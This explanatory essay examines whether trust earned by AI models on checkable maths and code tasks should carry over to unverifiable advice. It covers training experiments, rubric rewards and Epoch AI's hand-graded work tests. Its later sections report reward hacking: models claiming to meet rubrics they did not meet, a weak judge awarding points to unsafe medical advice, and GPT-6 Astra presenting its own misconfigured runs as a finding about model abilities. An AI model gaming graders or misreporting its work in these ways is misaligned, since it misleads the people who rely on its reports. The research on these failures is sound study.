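# Transfer of trust from verifiable to unverifiable AI outputs

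## What can be verified, and what a track record proves

Trust transfer occurs when people trust a source more or less on one kind of task because they have seen or heard that it did well or badly on another. AI researchers worry about transfer from work that a machine can check to work that nobody can check easily. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and the models' best-documented successes are in those fields. People then ask the same models whether they have a case against their landlord, why the Roman Republic fell, what a tariff will do to jobs and whether to move a parent into a care home. Someone who has watched a model solve hard equations may well trust its advice about the care home too, which could be sensible or a mistake.

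An output is verifiable if someone can establish that it is correct without much time, effort or expense, using a procedure that does not rely on trusting the model. It is unverifiable if no such procedure exists, or if the procedure is too slow, expensive or disputed for the user to apply, so verifiability is a matter of degree. The checker is whatever decides whether the output is correct, such as a program, a test or a person. Trust is a belief about how likely a system is to be right on a given task, and it is well calibrated when it matches the system's accuracy. Reliance is acting on the output instead of on one's own judgement or another source. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish trust from reliance, partly because people also rely on a system to save time or effort, without trusting it much.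 Over-deference is relying on a system more than its reliability on the task justifies.

Whether people over-defer to AI in unverifiable work depends on whether models are less reliable there, whether trust carries over from verifiable work, and whether too much of it does. It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these questions for evidence about the others. The third question is the hardest to settle. Researchers can measure misplaced reliance in programming or medicine against a known result, but as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, they have no such benchmark when a person defers to a model on a life choice or an ethical judgement.

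AI can be expected to be more reliable on some tasks than others because of how it is trained. The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training goes best when everyone agrees what a good solution is and when checks take seconds, can run in parallel, track quality closely and yield a graded score. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model earns a reward whenever a checker finds its answer correct. For other tasks, developers often use a reward model, a second model that has learned from human preferences to score whole responses. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made much the same prediction in a post that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced. Verifier's law is a well-argued expectation about training rather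 than an established law, and it leaves open how much skill carries over from checkable tasks to the rest.

### From proof checkers to open questions

The strictest check is a machine-checked proof. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that every step follows by the rules of logic, regardless of who wrote it. A reader still has to examine the statement of the theorem, because the program can't check whether it captures what the mathematician meant.

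A software test is nearly as quick but only partial. It runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Somebody also has to write the tests. Wei notes that people can make answers easier to check in this way, since anyone can mark an answer in seconds once an answer key or a good set of test cases exists.

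The next kind of check is looking things up, such as whether a court decision exists and contains the quoted sentence, or whether a letter bears the stated date. This takes minutes, or a trip to an archive, and each statement has to be checked separately. Checking all the claims in an essay can take longer than writing it.

Some answers can be tested only years later. Another of Wei's examples is a diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to show whether it does a population any good. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this "shaky verification" and gives two examples in which the check came only after the harm: chemists synthesised thalidomide before biologists could verify its long-term side effects, and financial engineers sold complex bundles of debt before the crash of 2008.

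At the far end there is no agreed standard, and people who share all the facts still disagree about what a right answer would be. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates work tasks from 1 to 10 by how verifiable they are. A task scores 10 if a program can check the result with certainty, and 1 if there is no finished product to inspect and judging the work takes rare experts who disagree with each other.

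Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives the idea a mathematical form. Write X for the prompt and Y for the target output. The reliability ceiling of a task is

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

where H(Y) measures how uncertain the output is before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. Whatever falls short of 1 splits into a gap that more information would close and a gap that no information would close, because the answer depends on taste or standpoint. Arithmetic and formal proofs have neither gap, and Majumdar calls them fully verifiable. Factual questions and medical diagnoses have only the closable gap, which makes them "ideally verifiable". Creative writing and open-ended advice have some of the permanent gap and count as unverifiable.

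This cleanly separates missing information from missing standards. It is a poor guide to when a user should trust an answer, though, because a question can have a definite answer that the user has no way to find. For example, the question of which side fired first at Lexington in 1775 has a definite answer, but the witnesses contradicted each other and historians have never settled it. For trust, the check that matters is the one a particular person can carry out before acting.

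A formal proof is the most verifiable kind of output, followed closely by a tested function. A legal citation or the date of a treaty can be looked up, the effect of a tariff takes years to show, and there is no agreed test for whether euthanasia is wrong. This ranking applies only to individual questions, because each of the six fields they come from has questions at several levels of verifiability.

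| Field | Checkable now | Checkable only later | No agreed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether a formal proof is valid | Whether a new theory proves useful | Which of two proofs is more illuminating |
| Code | Whether a function passes its tests | Whether the design survives years of changes | Which features the product ought to have |
| Law | Whether a cited case exists | How the appeal court will rule | How a judge ought to read a vague clause |
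| History | The date of a treaty | Whether a closed archive bears out a conjecture | How to divide the blame for a war |
| Policy | Last year's unemployment rate | Whether a tariff adds jobs | How many jobs a clean river is worth |
| Ethics | Whether a philosopher wrote a given sentence | Whether people regret following some advice | Whether euthanasia is wrong |

The middle column makes policy look a little easier to verify than it is, because even after ten years nobody can observe the same country without the tariff. Mathematics is also less consistently easy to check than its reputation suggests. *CAPE* (2025), a paper on turning requirements for models into automatic checks, cites a count by Su and colleagues in which only 60.3% of mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that a simple rule could check. The share was 45.4% for complex questions across several subjects.

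What can be verified also depends on who is checking. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes delegating a whole mobile app to AI systems without needing to read the code. Lumbroso could verify that the app served its purpose by trying it out. Lumbroso could also read and dispute the technical reasons behind it, but only someone who knew the platform could verify them.

### What an outsider can learn from a record

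In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two specialists who contradict each other. Laypeople know too little about the subject to rely on their own opinions. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they might use instead: the arguments each expert gives, the number of other experts who agree, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and the experts' track records.

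Arguments help less than one would hope. Most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice has no way to tell whether they are true. A quick and smooth reply may indicate mastery, but a well-coached witness can manage that too. (Language models are smooth on every subject, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users confuse polish with reliability.)

The number of experts who agree is a poor guide when they copy one another. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence. A second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A thousand disciples who repeat whatever their guru believes therefore add no support. The same condition applies when people ask one chatbot to confirm another's answer, because two models that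 learned from much the same text may share mistakes.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes check an expert's past answers, even though this seems to take expertise, because a statement is esoteric only from a certain position, and positions change. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone on the street there will be able to tell. Likewise, a car owner who could never have named the fault can see that the engine now starts. When someone keeps getting such things right in advance, and there are too many possible wrong answers for luck to explain it, the novice can infer that this person has information and methods that other people lack.

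A proof checker or a set of tests can show within seconds whether a model's answer is right, as the day of the eclipse does for an astronomer's prediction. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher Nguyen gives number theory as a likely example of a "subtle" domain, one where outsiders can't tell good work from bad, and admits to being unable to tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. Anyone with a proof checker can now tell them apart. So in mathematics and code, AI's track record provides a great deal of the kind of evidence Goldman was looking for.

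An AI's successes in mathematics and code are evidence about its reliability in those domains. For Goldman, a track record supports conclusions about an expert's further answers in the same domain, and by extension about people whom proven experts have trained or vouched for. Nguyen describes one legitimate way to extend trust to another domain, which is to show that successes people can check depend on it. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers build on it, and everybody can see that reactors run. AI's successes don't support its moral advice in this way, because no proof depends on the advice being good. Nguyen thinks morality is plausibly a "cognitive island", a domain that outsiders can't test and that isn't linked to one they can.

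Some philosophers argue that when a source's record shows it is reliably more accurate than you, mixing in your own opinion can only lower your accuracy, so you should let its verdict replace your reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sees the appeal of this view for AI but rejects it. Lange argues that the verdict should count as one weighty reason among others, and that users should hold back altogether when a question lies outside the system's validated domain. That condition is easy to apply to a program that reads X-rays, but the limits of the validated domain are much less clear for a chatbot that will discuss anything.

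### Experts who leave their field

People with excellent records in one field often pass judgement in another where they lack competence, which Ballantyne (2018) calls "epistemic trespassing" in a paper of that title. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace activism, and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. Medical researchers tested these claims and found no such effects.

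Experts who make judgments outside their field may argue that their skills transfer. Ballantyne tests this claim against a century of psychological research and finds mixed results. In a 1941 version of a classic 1908 experiment, schoolboys shot BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had heard an explanation of how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. This is near transfer, between two very similar situations. There is little evidence for far transfer, between dissimilar ones. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school.

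Ballantyne concludes that a good track record in one field doesn't show that a person's skills have transferred to another, because slight changes of setting can prevent transfer. Only a track record in the new field would show that. If a classical pianist who has never studied jazz claims to play bebop in the style of Oscar Peterson, the reasonable response is to ask for a performance.

Fields known to share a deep structure are an exception, and there are intermediate cases. In one study, historians and high school students worked through inconsistent documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still beat the students, so some expertise carried over, and more of it did between closely related fields. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley go further, arguing that trespassers, people who judge questions outside their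 own field, have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that a justified trespasser also needs a fine sense of how and to whom to defer.

A language model differs from Ballantyne's trespassers, partly in its favour. For Ballantyne, expertise requires enough evidence and the skill to weigh it. Trespassers typically lack the other field's evidence, whereas a model's training data includes a good deal of it, in statutes, medical journals and history books. It is less clear how well the model weighs that evidence, and whether it improves at this when its training rewards correct proofs. Ballantyne's remedy works less well for a model, though. A jazz audience can hear whether a pianist is any good, but someone who wants advice about euthanasia or a forecast for 2040 can't ask for a comparable demonstration.

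### How much should carry over

Statisticians have a standard formula for this kind of inference. Suppose someone has scored many models in field A and in field B. The best straight-line estimate of a new model's accuracy in B, given its accuracy in A, is

$$\text{expected } B = \text{mean}_B + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}\,(\text{observed } A - \text{mean}_A)$$

The means are averages across the models, and σ is the standard deviation, or spread, of their scores. The correlation ρ is 0 when scores in A have no linear relation to scores in B, and 1 when plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line.

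In an invented example, models average 70% in mathematics and 60% in law, with equal spreads, and a new model scores 95% in mathematics, 25 points above average. If the correlation ρ is 0.2, the estimate for its law score is 60 + 0.2 × 25 = 65%. If ρ is 0.8, the estimate is 80%. Even a perfect correlation gives only 85%, so a user who expects 95% in law expects too much whatever the value of ρ. The estimate is also much rougher when ρ is low. Actual law scores scatter around it with 60% of their original spread when ρ is 0.8, but 98% when ρ is 0.2, which is hardly better than not knowing the mathematics score.

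The value of ρ depends on which models are compared. In a comparison of models from several years, the newer ones will tend to beat the older ones at everything, which raises ρ. Among this year's leading models, whose makers have trained them hard on checkable tasks, ρ could be much lower. The formula also requires a mean for B. Researchers can calculate one for legal questions with settled answers, but not for the wrongness of euthanasia, because there are no scores to average.

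### The model and its checker

The "observed A" in that formula should be the model's own accuracy. What people mostly see is the accuracy of answers that have already survived a check, and the two can be far apart. Let p be the model's accuracy and d the share of wrong answers that the checker catches, and assume that the checker never rejects a right answer. Then the share of accepted answers that are right is

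$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

If a model gives 100 answers and 60 are right, a checker that catches 95% of the errors removes 38 of the 40 wrong ones. About 97% of the 62 accepted answers are right. With no checker, d, the share of errors caught, is 0, and 60% of the answers the user gets are right.

The filtered figure changes little with the quality of the model. If p is halved to 30%, the same checker still delivers answers that are right about 90% of the time. If the weaker model instead has a checker that catches 99% of errors, the figure rises to about 98%, higher than the stronger model achieved with the original checker. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has produced new mathematical results, deliberately uses this effect, and Wei describes it as a clever form of guess-and-check. A programmer who watches the tests fail twice before they pass gets some idea of p, but someone who sees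 only the version that passed gets almost none.

A user of checked outputs therefore learns the reliability of the model and the checker together, then uses the model alone in fields that have no checker. If we combine the two formulas, with the same averages as before and a generous ρ of 0.8, a user who enters the filtered 97% for mathematics expects about 82% accuracy in law, while entering the model's own accuracy of 60% gives an estimate of 52%.

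Transfer can still be rational. If ρ is positive, a good result in mathematics should raise one's estimate for law somewhat, and a person who doesn't raise it at all is also making a mistake, which researchers call underreliance. The dispute is over how much trust should transfer, and settling it requires knowing the size of ρ among current models, how accurate they are when nothing filters their answers, and how far people's trust actually moves.

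## A training experiment that compares verifiable and open-ended rewards

The correlation ρ between checkable and uncheckable work depends partly on whether rewarding a model for correct proofs also makes it a better adviser. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small models by varying the training questions and the type of reward separately.

### Two ways to reward a model

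Developers start from a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. It learns a lot this way, but it is bad at answering questions and often rambles until it hits a length limit. Reinforcement learning then improves it by trial and error. The model writes responses, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

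In RLVR, every prompt comes with a reference answer. One of the prompts that Yin and colleagues used asks for the probability that a number is odd if it consists of the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 in random order. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A program extracts the final answer, compares it with the reference answer, 3/4, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In symbols, training maximises

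$$J_{\text{check}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[r_{\text{ver}}(x,y)\big], \qquad r_{\text{ver}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \text{ans}(y)\equiv a(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here x is a prompt, y is a response from the model π with parameters θ, and E is the average over prompts and responses. The final answer in the response is ans(y), and the reference answer is a(x). Training adjusts θ to maximize the average share of correct final answers. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation.

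A request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, which is one of the chat prompts in the experiment, has no a(x). For prompts like this, developers collect pairs of responses, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to give the preferred response a higher score. In the usual version, the gap between the two scores sets the predicted chance that people prefer one to the other. A lead of one point means about 73%. Training then maximises

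$$J_{\text{pref}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}_x(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The term r_φ is the reward model's score for a response. The KL term measures how far the model's responses have drifted from those of a reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that drift. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

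Training includes a drift penalty because the reward model only approximates what people like. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that raising the reward model's score beyond a certain point makes responses worse according to a better measure. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that reward models reward superficial features such as length and formatting, and that training them takes many human comparisons. Flattery of users is another known side effect of training with a reward model.

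A program that compares two numbers has few of these problems, which largely explains why developers put so much training effort into checkable tasks. Wei argues that a neural network learns most when it can take many small steps with a lot of signal in each, and quick, accurate checks provide that. The research group Epoch AI traces the current wave of this training to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. Developers have since widened the range of tasks, and in September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments for this kind of training. However, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of the models is open-ended, including advice, explanations and creative writing.

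### What the experiment varied

Developers usually pair mathematics prompts with a checker and chat prompts with a reward model, so comparing the resulting models can't show whether a difference comes from the prompts or the reward. Yin and colleagues therefore combined prompts and rewards in different ways and kept everything else the same. Each main run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with about four billion parameters, and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts. All runs used PPO, an optimiser that raises the probability of responses that score better than expected and limits how far each update can go. Yin and colleagues set β to 0 so that a drift penalty wouldn't complicate the comparison.

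The prompts came from three pools of competition mathematics problems, web questions with reference answers, and chat requests on all sorts of subjects. The web questions were mostly in science and engineering, with smaller shares from business, economics and history. A program checked the mathematics, and a small model compared the answers to the web questions with their references. In other runs, a reward model scored the responses without seeing a reference answer, whichever pool the prompts came from.

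The experiment tested checkable skills with MATH500 (500 competition problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems), and open-ended skills with AlpacaEval 2 (805 instructions) and Arena-Hard (500 difficult requests). On the two open-ended benchmarks, another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, compared each response with one from an older version of GPT-4 and chose the better one. The scores on these two are win rates, and AlpacaEval's is corrected for length.

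| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

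### An asymmetry

Every kind of training improved mathematics and code by similar amounts. The chat run scored 79.2 on MATH500, against 79.8 for the run trained on mathematics with a checker, although only 4.4% of the chat run's prompts were about mathematics and no program checked its answers. The run with the checker had its clearest advantage on AIME, a much harder competition, where it scored 14.3 against 11.7 for the chat run.

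This is slightly at odds with verifier's law, which implies that a checker should matter most in mathematics. The base model probably already had most of the skill, and almost any sensible reward brought it out. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4. Longer training of larger models, which has to build new skill, may depend much more on checkers.

Open-ended skill depended heavily on both the prompts and the reward. The chat run won 61.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, about twice as many as the mathematics run. Replacing the checker with a reward model raised the win rate only from 29.9% to 34.3% when the prompts were mathematics problems, but from 35.1% to 47.8% when they were web questions. More checkable data didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a checker on 46 times as many web questions, won 30.3%. A checker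 that scores only the final answer gives clear and muddled explanations the same reward, so it doesn't push the model towards clarity.

Training on mathematics still improved open-ended answers, producing 45% of the chat run's gain on AlpacaEval and 71% of its gain on Arena-Hard. Taken at face value, that is substantial transfer from checkable to uncheckable work, and it supports letting some trust carry over.

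Much of this gain may come from learning to finish an answer, though, which wins many comparisons against a model that often doesn't. The untrained model hit the length limit on 25.6% of the Arena-Hard requests, and the model trained on mathematics did so on 3.2%. Yin and colleagues also repeated the mathematics run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model already trained to follow instructions. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2, while chat training raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. Its MATH500 score also rose only from 43.6 to 46.8, so the mathematics training may have had less effect on this model. But these results give little sign that mathematics training makes an existing assistant better at open-ended work.

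Developers can get both kinds of gain by mixing mathematics and chat prompts in training. A run with half of each, all scored by the reward model, reached 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval. The order of training also matters, as the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2 after it was trained further on mathematics with a checker.

The published scores also allow a rough estimate of ρ. Across the eight models that Yin and colleagues trained from Qwen3-4B-Base with different mixtures of prompts and rewards, the correlation between MATH500 and AlpacaEval scores is about 0.08. Including the untrained model, which is bad at both, raises it to about 0.75. Both figures are imprecise because the eight mathematics scores lie within 3.4 points of each other, and two runs that differed only in their random seed came out 2 points apart. Still, the difference shows how much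 ρ depends on which models are compared. A model that scores about 79% on MATH500 might win 30% or 61% of the open-ended comparisons.

### Preferences instead of correctness

An AlpacaEval score is based on which of two answers another model chose, without checking either against outside sources. A fluent legal memo with an invented precedent could therefore beat a duller one whose precedents are real. The chat run's lead shows that it writes answers the judge tends to choose, which is only loosely related to being right about law or history.

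Yin and colleagues checked whether the result depended on their judge. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat run still came first, but it won only 21.9% of the AlpacaEval comparisons, and the mathematics run won 8.9%. The chat run's lead shrank from 31 points to 13. The order therefore looks reliable, but the size of the gap varies with the judge. Longer answers don't explain the order, which stayed the same on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. Part of the lead could come from the reward model and the judges favoring similar answers, since they all learned from human preferences or from text that reflects them.

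GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with definite answers, comes closer to measuring knowledge outside mathematics. Mathematics training with a checker left the score unchanged at 43.4, and chat training raised it to 49.0. Repeat runs differed by 4 points on this test, so the chat gain could be mostly noise.

The experiment's models also differ greatly from the ones people consult. Yin and colleagues found the same asymmetry at eight billion parameters, but the leading commercial models are much larger and have had far more training with both verifiable and open-ended rewards. The models in the experiment all answered without the long private reasoning that current models often do first. Such reasoning might carry over from mathematics to legal questions better than this experiment could show. Evidence about frontier models has to come from directly grading their work on tasks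 that require judgement.

### Rubrics, reference answers and rival drafts

If a missing checker is what holds back open-ended skills, an obvious remedy is to build one. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, do it with rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for a good answer to one particular question. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

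where c is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight of that criterion. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, a correct final answer.

One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acid too fast is dangerous, so the reference answer recommends about 150 at first. The rubric has two essential criteria, using the formula and recommending the safe dose, each weighted 1.0. Three important criteria are weighted 0.7 each, an optional one 0.3, and one for avoiding a typical mistake 0.9. A response that calculated 780 correctly and used the patient's data, but recommended the whole amount at once, would meet criteria worth 1.7 out of 5.3. It would earn a reward of 0.32 even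 though its advice could hurt the patient.

Gunjal and colleagues trained some models with a judge that scored answers against rubrics, and others with a judge that simply gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10. The rubric-trained models scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with scoring rubrics written by physicians. This gain is less impressive because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the test. On GPQA, where answers are either right or wrong, the gain was at most 7%.

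The rubrics also depended on someone knowing the answer. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write them from reference answers, and without those answers the HealthBench score dropped from 35.9% to 32.0%. Nobody can supply a reference answer for how to divide the blame for a war, as a hospital can for drug doses.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference answer but no judge. After the model has written its reasoning, the method replaces the model's final answer with the reference answer and calculates the probability the model assigns to each word of it. The reward is the average of these probabilities minus the average without the reasoning, so reasoning that makes the right answer more likely earns more. This method can score answers in ordinary prose, which rule-based programs often mark wrongly. The trained model scored 56.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of hard questions across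 many subjects, up from 45.3 before training. Training with an ordinary rule-based checker reached 55.1, less than a point lower.

Creative writing has no reference answers, so *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge that compares two drafts. The model writes a group of responses to the same request, the program picks one at random as the standard, and each of the others gets a reward if the judge prefers it to the standard. The model's score on WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing, rose from 6.89 to 8.29.

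For comparison, Jia and colleagues also trained a model with an ordinary reward model, and its responses became largely unreadable. It scored 8.87 on WritingBench, higher than the model whose responses were still readable. Only a separate scoring model, which they had found to agree closely with human judgements, ranked the readable model higher.

Motwani and colleagues change the reward criteria during training to try to stop the model from exploiting a fixed target. A frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of stories on one criterion, such as plot, and every 100 training steps they add another criterion, which gets half of the total weight. Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. This is the most convincing of the four results because people did the judging. However, it covers short stories, where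 satisfying the reader is close to being the goal, whereas a reader can be mistaken in preferring one legal opinion to another.

### Pleasing the grader

Reward hacking happens when a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to measure. It can happen with checkers too, but open-ended rewards leave much more room for it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the original rubric method, measured how much of it occurs. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three frontier models from different companies regrade the answers against the same rubrics.

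GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the earlier rubric study, was the weak judge here. On medical questions, all three frontier models rejected 39% of the points it newly awarded early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error by the weak judge was to award the point when a response met only half of a criterion. In the bicarbonate rubric, one criterion requires the calculation steps and a note about the lower, safer dose. A judge that overlooked the missing note would raise the reward for the dangerous answer from 0.32 to 0.45.

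A better judge didn't solve the problem, however. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three frontier models to compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about 1.1 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

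The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should include, and only 8.6% to errors and other things it should avoid. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should mention, but it is nearly impossible to list every way an answer could mislead. The trained models wrote longer answers that made more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call this only a correlation. Their reference judges are also models, though on individual criteria they agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other.

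Several groups are working on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria at each training step so that the rubric keeps changing. When Motwani and colleagues tried something similar on stories, the win rate against the original model rose from 57.5% to 65.7%. Their own method reached 73.9%. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to exploit them.

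In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in rubric training increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the question asked for. By step 600, all eight of the model's responses received full marks for 41.2% of the prompts, so the rubric no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones for those prompts. The researchers then had to instruct the judge not to give marks for such claims alone. A user who has no rubric and can't check the derivation may well be just as easily reassured.

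## Epoch AI's hand-graded test of real work

In 2026 Epoch AI gave leading commercial models some of its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the top scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks. No model met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

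### Work for a new hire

In a smaller first test, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI some tasks from Ho's own job. It failed all of them, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger test that followed in October. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), each model got about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

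The score is the share of rubric items that the work met, and the rubric lists what Epoch would require of a person. If a model scored 100%, Epoch could hand the task over to it. Epoch had already partly handed over a simple chart-making task, which it dropped from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% each. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to doing the job, since they may be earning their points on the easy items. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning one into an experiment that somebody could run.

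The leading commercial models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that needed judgement, roughly as verifier's law would predict. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much a model may write) too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A test that only checks whether the code runs would miss this mistake, and so would a reader of the finished report who didn't check the settings.

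The graphic design failure was easier to see. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a graph cluttered with far too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart from the same assignment.

Some of the November results were better. Two Claude models analysed a data center about as well as a contractor would. On the research tasks, though, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference matters in fields without a checker, where a user who can't judge an answer may have only a model to ask for a second opinion.

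### Level on the index, 17 points apart

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) condenses a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch borrows the method from psychologists who analyse exams. It gives each model a single level of capability, gives each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

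Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch finds the values that best fit the known scores, then rescales the capabilities. On the resulting scale, the leading models of late 2026 score between about 165 and 175. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record 174 for Fable 5.2.

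| Model | Round | ECI | Hand-graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |

The two November leaders scored about the same on the index, but the human graders put them 17 points apart. This is probably partly because models can reach the same total with different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down an earlier reading of the index, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. None of Epoch's five work areas calls for research mathematics, and several involve building things on a computer. Counting mathematics in the index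 therefore raises the scores of OpenAI's models for a skill that this work barely uses.

The newer models seem to have kept this profile. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested them on 206 professional tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, finance and law. They describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering.

The graders also scored skills that few benchmarks measure, such as noticing which results matter and improving a first draft. Two models that are equally good at producing right answers can differ considerably in these skills.

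Chance could also explain part of the gap. If luck typically moves a model's score on a single task by 20 points in either direction, the average over 11 tasks would typically be off by about 6 points, and the difference between two models by about 8.5. The 17-point gap is twice that, so it is probably real, but its true size could range from almost nothing to more than 30 points.

Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own tasks, so we can't conclude that Fable 5.2 simply has better judgement. The two tests rank the models differently, though both cover professional work that a company would pay for.

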